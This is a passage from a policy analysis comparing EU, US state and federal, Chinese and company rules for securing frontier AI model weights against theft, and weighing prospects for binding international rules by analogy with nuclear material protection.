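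RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The benchmarks have less official standing than INFCIRC/225 because no group of governments negotiated or approved them.

### What others have built on the scale

The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and secure chips, and adds them to a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

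Under the draft, the most sensitive weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave", which works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave occupies a single building and belongs to a network with no outside connections.
2. Its computers run only code that the company has tested and signed.
3. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so a large transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media.
4. Nobody works alone in areas that hold protected information, and critical operations on the model need two people's authorisation.

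The two-person rule resembles the US rule for nuclear weapon stores. The third measure may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

Despite its title, the draft is not binding. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a building complied, whereas the 2005 Amendment calls for an independent regulator. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, a problem nuclear operators share.

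*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues more firmly that private firms cannot achieve SL5. Each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. The same is true of guarding the research reactor's fuel.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that outside classified buildings, including in ordinary commercial data centres, existing standards rarely recommend adequate protection against spies who read a computer's stray electromagnetic signals. It suggests extending proven standards to AI data centres until somebody develops one for them.

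### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty. Article 55(1)(d) requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the European Commission lists as under review. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 115* page extends the protection to the model's whole life, and the recital mentions theft and securing weights.

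"Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate" in the 2005 Amendment. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. Companies that don't follow the Code have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the guide *Article 55*.

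Under the Code's security commitment, quoted in Future of Life Institute (2025), a company first defines a goal that names the attackers its security should stop (Measure 6.1). It then adopts measures to meet that goal, including guarding against insiders and protecting unreleased weights (Measure 6.2). The Code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

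An earlier draft of the Code apparently went further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published templates to help companies write policies in line with the Code. Its older template, which followed the Code's third draft according to a later METR page (2025), requires security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The summary of its August 2025 template, published after the final Code appeared, says only that security must protect against "threat actors" (METR, 2025). The templates are indirect evidence and do not explain the change, but the change resembles the removal of INFCIRC/225 from the plans for the 2005 Amendment.

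The EU has much stronger enforcement powers than the nuclear treaty provides. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as powers to use in sequence, starting with a request for documents. The Commission can fine a company solely for refusing that request or giving misleading answers.

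An official could therefore ask a company which attackers it had named in its security goal, and why it considered its measures sufficient. The experts of 2001 did not want such questions asked about nuclear sites. The Act also keeps what the Commission learns confidential. However, access to a model for evaluation does not give the Commission a right to visit a data centre and test its guards, so it may have to judge security largely from paperwork.

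### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, carry out and publish a safety framework (California Legislature). Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An earlier version of the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for these plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025).

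The law relies on publicity to discourage weak security plans, since a company that publishes one risks criticism. A company that ignores its own plan risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a detailed plan would help thieves, so companies may black out parts of it to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a company's security measures are good.

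Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of weights, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The definition covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this part of the law, a company would not have to report the kind of theft that is hardest to detect, in which a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model and nobody is harmed.

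Illinois has gone a little further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft, tampering and unauthorised access. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it takes effect in January 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the act also provides for third-party audits. These could give outsiders more to rely on than a company's own description of its safeguards, depending on what the auditors may examine and publish.

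### Washington

No US federal law sets a security level for frontier weights. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Its operative sections deal mainly with defending government networks and assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Under one section, developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order says this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions of the government's access, but does not specify how developers should guard the weights in their own data centres.

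The government can also act quickly through export controls. According to Mills, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to require an export licence before the company transferred its Mythos and Fable models abroad or to foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safety restrictions. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. An export control of this kind limits who may receive a model, but it does not require the company to improve its security and would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

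Two bills in Congress would set stricter rules, but Mills reports that neither had reached a floor vote by 20 September 2026. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 18 September, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would concern the model's danger more than the security of its weights. The other bill, from March, would require third-party audits.

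RAND researchers who compared seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. But a federal rule could apply only to the few companies with the most dangerous models, much as the strictest nuclear protection applies only to Category I material. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued at the end of November that the security of these companies should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

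### China

Chinese rules for generative AI mostly govern the content models generate for the public. The main national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers training data, model security and harmful content. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, though companies have good reason to follow it when they seek official approval for a public service. It does not set levels of weight protection for different kinds of attackers.

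China's older Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a five-grade security scheme, in which a system's grade depends on how much harm an attack would do. Systems in the third grade and above need regular outside assessments, and the police oversee the scheme. It probably covers the computers that hold a Chinese company's weights, although the government did not design it for them. China may therefore check the general security of these systems more closely than the United States does. Several leading Chinese companies publish model weights, and theft is no longer an issue for those models.

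### What companies promise

Because the law sets no fixed security level, company policies are the most specific source. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of Anthropic, which uses its own levels. Under its ASL-3 standard, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover state operations that use new methods designed for the target. It corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, and Anthropic said that it expected to need a higher standard against state-level attackers.

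The same review scored Anthropic at 10 per cent on whether it had set measurable thresholds for containing its models. Its policy vaguely estimated how much it should spend on security, which the reviewers thought useful but not enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends up to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This goal is clearer, but recommending it does not show that the company's data centres meet it.

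Other companies promise less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. According to the report, current security might not withstand sophisticated attackers.

Outsiders usually cannot check these promises. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a specialist gave a personal estimate of the industry's security because the real levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. A company that allowed this would miss one of RAND's requirements for SL2, whatever its policy said about stopping organised crime. Practice may have improved since then, but the companies' published policies don't establish that.

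### Which rules cross borders?

The table compares the main rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Does it set a level? | Who checks? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate"; under the Code, the company names the attackers | The European Commission | Little, since what the Commission obtains is confidential |
| California's SB 53 | No | No routine outside inspection; the state can seek penalties | The company's framework, with redactions |
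| Illinois's act, from 2027 | It requires safeguards but names no RAND level | Third-party auditors | A framework |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody, for the security of weights | Nothing on the security of weights |
| China's five-grade scheme | Yes, for computer systems in general | Outside assessors and the police | Little |
| Company frameworks | Sometimes | Mostly the company itself | The framework, but rarely test results |

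Apart from conditions on chip exports and proposals for an international agreement, the EU's Act, which binds in 27 states, is the only one of these measures that several countries share. It also applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Because Article 55 covers a model's physical infrastructure, it seems to include an American data centre that holds a model on sale in Europe. The Act makes market access depend on compliance, much as port security rules do for foreign ships. American companies have largely accepted this, and OpenAI counts US firms' signatures of the Code among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

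But the duty applies to companies that want European customers, not to the American or Chinese government. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research could also argue that the duty did not apply. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal use to become more valuable than selling access, so the models most worth stealing may be the hardest to regulate under European law.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government intended it to be used in developing a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, an industry standards body. Companies in many countries could adopt such a standard, but, as with INFCIRC/225, it would bind them only if a law or contract required it.

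## Would governments accept binding international rules on securing AI weights?

Governments probably won't soon accept binding rules that set a level of protection for AI weights and let foreigners check it. Many governments without frontier developers might sign such a treaty, but the United States and China, whose companies hold most of the weights worth stealing, would very likely refuse. A vaguer duty to give weights "appropriate" protection has a better chance. This forecast rests on the nuclear record and on what governments have said about AI, because they have not yet negotiated a rule of this kind.

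### A sample clause

Suppose a treaty required each party to ensure that weights above a set capability are protected to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates, terrorists and insiders. If a company in a member country trained a model above that threshold, its government would need a law requiring SL3 and a regulator able to enforce it. If the company let researchers keep the weights on their laptops and the regulator did nothing, another party could point to a written requirement that the company had not met. Under the 2005 Amendment, a similar complaint about a plutonium store would depend on what "appropriate" means.

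The threshold would be harder to write than the IAEA's table of nuclear categories. Five kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, but the computing needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to test the models, and governments could argue over the tests.

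### The five exclusions again

As worded, the clause would make a technical standard compulsory, which is one of the five things nuclear experts agreed in 2001 to exclude. It would also cover military weights unless the drafters exempted them. It does not mention reports, peer review or oversight, but the parties would soon ask how to tell whether the others were complying. The last column of the table is a judgement about each government's interests, since none has stated a position on these exact points.

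| Excluded in 2001 | Equivalent for weights | Who would probably refuse again |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how a state carries out protection | An annual notice that the regulator has tested each company covered | Few governments, if the notice left out the results; the United States and China, if it included them |
| Peer review | A visit to a data centre by foreign security experts | The United States and China, at least where the experts came from the other country |
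| Mandatory INFCIRC/225 | SL3, or a similar level, written into the treaty | The United States, China and probably several European governments |
| Mandatory international oversight | A body that can demand evidence from governments | The United States and China |
| Military material | Weights that armed forces and intelligence agencies use | Every government that has them |

The row on technical standards matters most because the clause would require little without an agreed level. Drafters could replace "to an agreed level" with "taking account of international guidance", but in 2001 some governments ruled out even a duty to give INFCIRC/225 "due consideration".

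### What governments have said

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They include Germany, which in 1999 had called revision of the nuclear treaty "inopportune", and South Africa, which has often been sceptical about stronger nuclear security. The nuclear experts of 2001 would not have named standards and verification together as a goal. But agreeing to explore an institution commits governments to very little, and neither the United States nor China signed.

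The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent outside evaluation. Each government therefore still chooses its own standards, much as Principle A of the nuclear treaty leaves the system of protection to each state. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations and recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents.

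The Paris Call does not mention the theft of weights. It comes closest when developers acknowledge the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, which a thief with a copy of the weights could do. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Two weeks later, President Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed it (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*).

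At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica lists elements including shared safety measures, clear standards, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Weight security could fit under several of these, although the list does not mention it.

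The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His point fits aviation security better than nuclear security, because ICAO audits airport security but no international body audits how countries guard plutonium. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

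The United States accepts much of the reasoning behind such rules. When the Commerce Department introduced new controls on weights in January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025) cited findings by government experts that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. But the US government has been hostile to international rule-making. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. A year later, AI executives brought together by President Trump signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

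American interests have also changed since the nuclear talks. In 1998 the United States proposed binding rules that would mostly have required other countries to improve their security. A treaty on AI weights would apply mainly to American companies, and the US government would have to answer to other governments for those companies' failures.

China's position is harder to predict. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. China might therefore join talks at the UN but stay out of a treaty that appeared to be an exclusive US-led group. It does not oppose all outside checks, since it has accepted an ICAO security audit and asked the IAEA for a nuclear peer review, but a leading AI laboratory is much more sensitive than an airport.

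### Thieves among the signatories

Governments rarely suspect one another of planning to steal civil plutonium, but the most capable thieves of AI weights are intelligence agencies. A treaty on securing weights would achieve little unless the states that run those agencies joined. If it required SL4 or SL5 security, the United States would be promising China to protect American weights from Chinese spies. China has no reason to ask for this protection, which the United States already has every reason to provide.

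This also makes peer review harder. In 1974 Goldschmidt worried that the IAEA could not keep a secret. A foreign expert who learned how a data centre limits outgoing traffic might work for a government trying to get past that limit. Excluding experts from rival countries would help, as the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes inspectors from the country that requests an inspection. But an expert from a third country can also pass information on.

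The parties could agree to a less demanding standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls "superpower-proof" information security implausible and proposes defending against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, which is close to SL3. The United States and China could both accept this standard, because neither would want terrorists to steal the other's model and use it to develop a biological weapon, and neither would have to give up espionage. This is the most promising bargain available to them, and it rests on a common interest like the one behind the nuclear treaties.

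If a government secretly stole a model, terrorists might want its copy. The sample clause would require the government to guard that copy to SL3, but no regulator could check this unless the government admitted the theft.

### Weights that anyone can download

Several leading AI developers publish their model weights, whereas no country gives away plutonium. Published weights are unprotected, so a treaty that required protection for every model above a threshold would in effect ban publishing those models. If the treaty exempted published weights, a company could avoid the cost of SL3 security by publishing its own.

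The American rule of January 2025 dealt with this by setting a threshold that rose as open models improved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption. Suppose the best open model scores 95 on an agreed test and a company must guard a closed model that scores 100. If a developer elsewhere releases an open model that scores 101, the company no longer has to guard its own. This is reasonable for the company, since few thieves would then bother to steal its model. But under a treaty with this exemption, one developer could end everyone's obligations, even from a country that hadn't joined.

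To prevent this, governments would have to agree to prohibit publication above a fixed threshold, which is a much larger demand than better security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in *Geopolitical considerations* that either opening or restricting American weights could have unpredictable effects, including a more fragmented internet. The Paris Call, whose signatories include the French developer Mistral and the open-model host Hugging Face, speaks of preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

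The argument against publishing weights is that publication cannot be undone. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that anyone can get public weights, including terrorists, who are far more likely than states to make biological weapons. Both arguments could be right about different models, since a small model that helps researchers study safety is worth sharing but one that reliably explains how to make a pathogen is not. Governments would have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its weights are kept private, and China and France both have companies that gain from a high threshold.

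### Military copies

Xinhua reports that Guterres warned the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring. Nuclear negotiators had a fairly clear line, because warhead stores and civil reactors are usually in different places and have different owners. But an army and an insurance company can use the same AI model, and either copy would be equally valuable to a thief.

A broad military exemption would therefore be easy to abuse. A government could sign one defence contract with its leading developer and declare the model exempt. Drafters could limit the exemption to copies on military or intelligence networks, so the company's own copy stayed covered. Governments could probably accept this limit, though it would leave the military copies to national rules, as the nuclear treaty does with most of the world's highly enriched uranium.

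### Few holders, common attackers, private guards

In other ways, weights suit international rules better than nuclear material does. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, and most are in the United States or China. According to Guterres in allAfrica, the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. A treaty on weights would therefore impose real costs on only a handful of governments at first, and most others could join without spending much. But any one of that handful could make the treaty fail.

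Threats to AI weights also differ less between countries than threats to nuclear material do. Japan could cite its low crime rate as a reason for lighter nuclear security. But hackers can attack servers from abroad, so a company in a peaceful country needs much the same network defences as any other. Employees may still be easier to bribe or threaten in some countries than in others, though RAND's security levels already describe attackers without reference to where the company is.

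A reactor's defences depend on police and soldiers, but most protection for AI weights consists of software, hardware and company rules. Foreign experts could examine many of these measures without learning where police are stationed. This argument for binding rules is weaker at the highest security levels, where companies need government help to vet staff and to learn about state attackers.

It may also be easier to check how weights are protected without exposing the protections. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) proposes common technical frameworks for securing weights, while each developer keeps its measures confidential. It suggests methods that would let third parties verify this security without access to the weights, and cites nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. Another precedent is cryptography, where countries developed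 common standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations secure. An encryption method can be public because its strength depends on a secret key. Some protections for weights work the same way, but others, such as a list of who may enter the server room, need to stay secret.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests that special hardware could hold the weights and enforce rules on their use. Governments could then verify commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it. But they would have to trust the hardware, and a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a device made in the United States.

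These differences weaken two of the reasons governments gave for keeping nuclear security under national control, that threats vary and that protection is a job for the police. They weaken the argument from secrecy less, and the main holders of AI weights are more suspicious of each other than the main holders of nuclear material are. On balance, weights seem slightly better suited than nuclear material to shared technical standards, but less suited to inspection by rivals.

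### Chips as leverage

INFCIRC/225 became binding mainly because countries that wanted uranium had to accept it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which American export law controls. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have used this power to impose security conditions around the world.

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union, could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under tight restrictions. All other countries, including the other 17 EU members, faced limits that a buyer could raise by accepting security conditions.

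For a data-centre company in Poland, one of those 17, the rule would have worked roughly like this:

1. The company could buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year under an exception for small orders.
2. To buy many more, it could apply to become an approved user. Morrison Foerster puts the limit for such a company at up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.
3. It would have to meet security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists ownership, staff, supply chains, cybersecurity specific to AI, and FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data.
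4. If another firm ran the building or its guards, the company would have to identify that firm and might need written assurances from it.

The same rule controlled weights directly. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from the United States required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, though exports to the 18 partners could qualify for an exception. The rule also tried to secure the places where foreign companies might train or store their own weights.

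In some respects this was stronger than a uranium supply agreement, because the conditions named a detailed standard and a buyer had to meet them before receiving large quantities of chips. But the standard was American, so no other government had a say in it. The rule also did not bind the two countries that matter most. It did not require American laboratories to improve their security, and the United States could hardly set conditions for Chinese data centres while refusing to sell them chips.

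The rule never took full effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Chip makers and AI companies had argued that the rule would hold back development, and EU officials had worried about their supply of chips. The department promised a replacement.

After that, the US government set terms deal by deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced it had approved large chip sales to two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such terms may be as strict as the old rule, but they don't create a common standard that other buyers can expect or other suppliers can copy. Uranium suppliers did better because Australia, Canada and the United States all wrote the same document into treaties that a new government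 could not quickly drop.

Countries that buy AI services have some leverage. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". A developer would find it much harder to give up the European market than to ignore Barbados. The EU's AI Act already links market access to "adequate" cybersecurity, and other large markets could copy that without waiting for a treaty. Setting conditions for companies may be easier than asking the American or Chinese government to accept a duty.

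### What treaty proposals would do

The most developed proposal goes far beyond securing weights. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, drafted an agreement to stop its development. Under the agreement, which the United States and China would lead, training above 10²⁴ operations would stop, inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Their overview lists controls on chips, training and research, but no duty to guard existing weights.

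Such an agreement would make that duty more important. If training stopped, stolen weights would keep their value for years because no better models would appear. Inspectors would also work close to the machines that hold the weights. The proposal concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the agreement does not exist. It therefore suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as earlier arms control agreements did. Weight security could be one of those early steps, because it does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

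Allies could agree on binding rules among themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project led by the United States, in which allied states and companies would train a frontier model on a shared cluster. The cluster would have to withstand espionage by states. Partners might want copies of the weights in their own countries, so one option is to transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each. The licence could require a level of protection and allow visits, much as a uranium agreement can. This avoids the hardest problem because allies are less likely to steal from each other, but each copy gives outsiders another target.

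### From guidance to inspection

The outcomes below run from the weakest to the strictest. The chances are rough judgements about the period to 2030.

| Outcome | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, non-binding guidance on protecting weights | INFCIRC/225 | Likely |
| Security conditions for chips, model licences and access to markets | Uranium supply agreements | Likely, and partly in place |
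| An agreement among allies with a fixed level and mutual visits | No close equivalent | Possible |
| A worldwide duty to give "appropriate" protection | The 2005 Amendment | Unlikely, but plausible later |
| A worldwide treaty with a fixed level and no inspections | The American draft of 1998 | Very unlikely |
| A worldwide treaty with inspections | None | Remote |

A worldwide duty to secure AI weights ranks low partly because ratification is slow, as it was for the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. An agreement among five or six allies could take effect much sooner, even with stricter terms.

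A public disaster would do the most to move governments toward binding rules, but the effect would depend on the kind of disaster. If criminals stole a model and used it to shut down hospitals in several countries, governments would have a common enemy and a reason to demand minimum security from one another, as they did for airports and ports after September 2001. But if an intelligence agency secretly stole a model, the victim would probably classify its defences and expel foreign experts, making a treaty less likely.

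Better verification would also help, though probably not before 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Until inspectors can check a data centre without learning how to break into it, rivals have good reason to refuse them access.

A threshold for AI models could be out of date in two years, so governments could also choose a faster legal route. If the institution proposed in the September call could adopt standards without waiting for ratification, as ICAO's Council does, governments could start with a low standard that many of them would accept and raise it as models improved. The nuclear experts of 2001 opposed an easier procedure of this kind, so the governments most worried about their sovereignty would probably object most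 strongly to this part of the charter.
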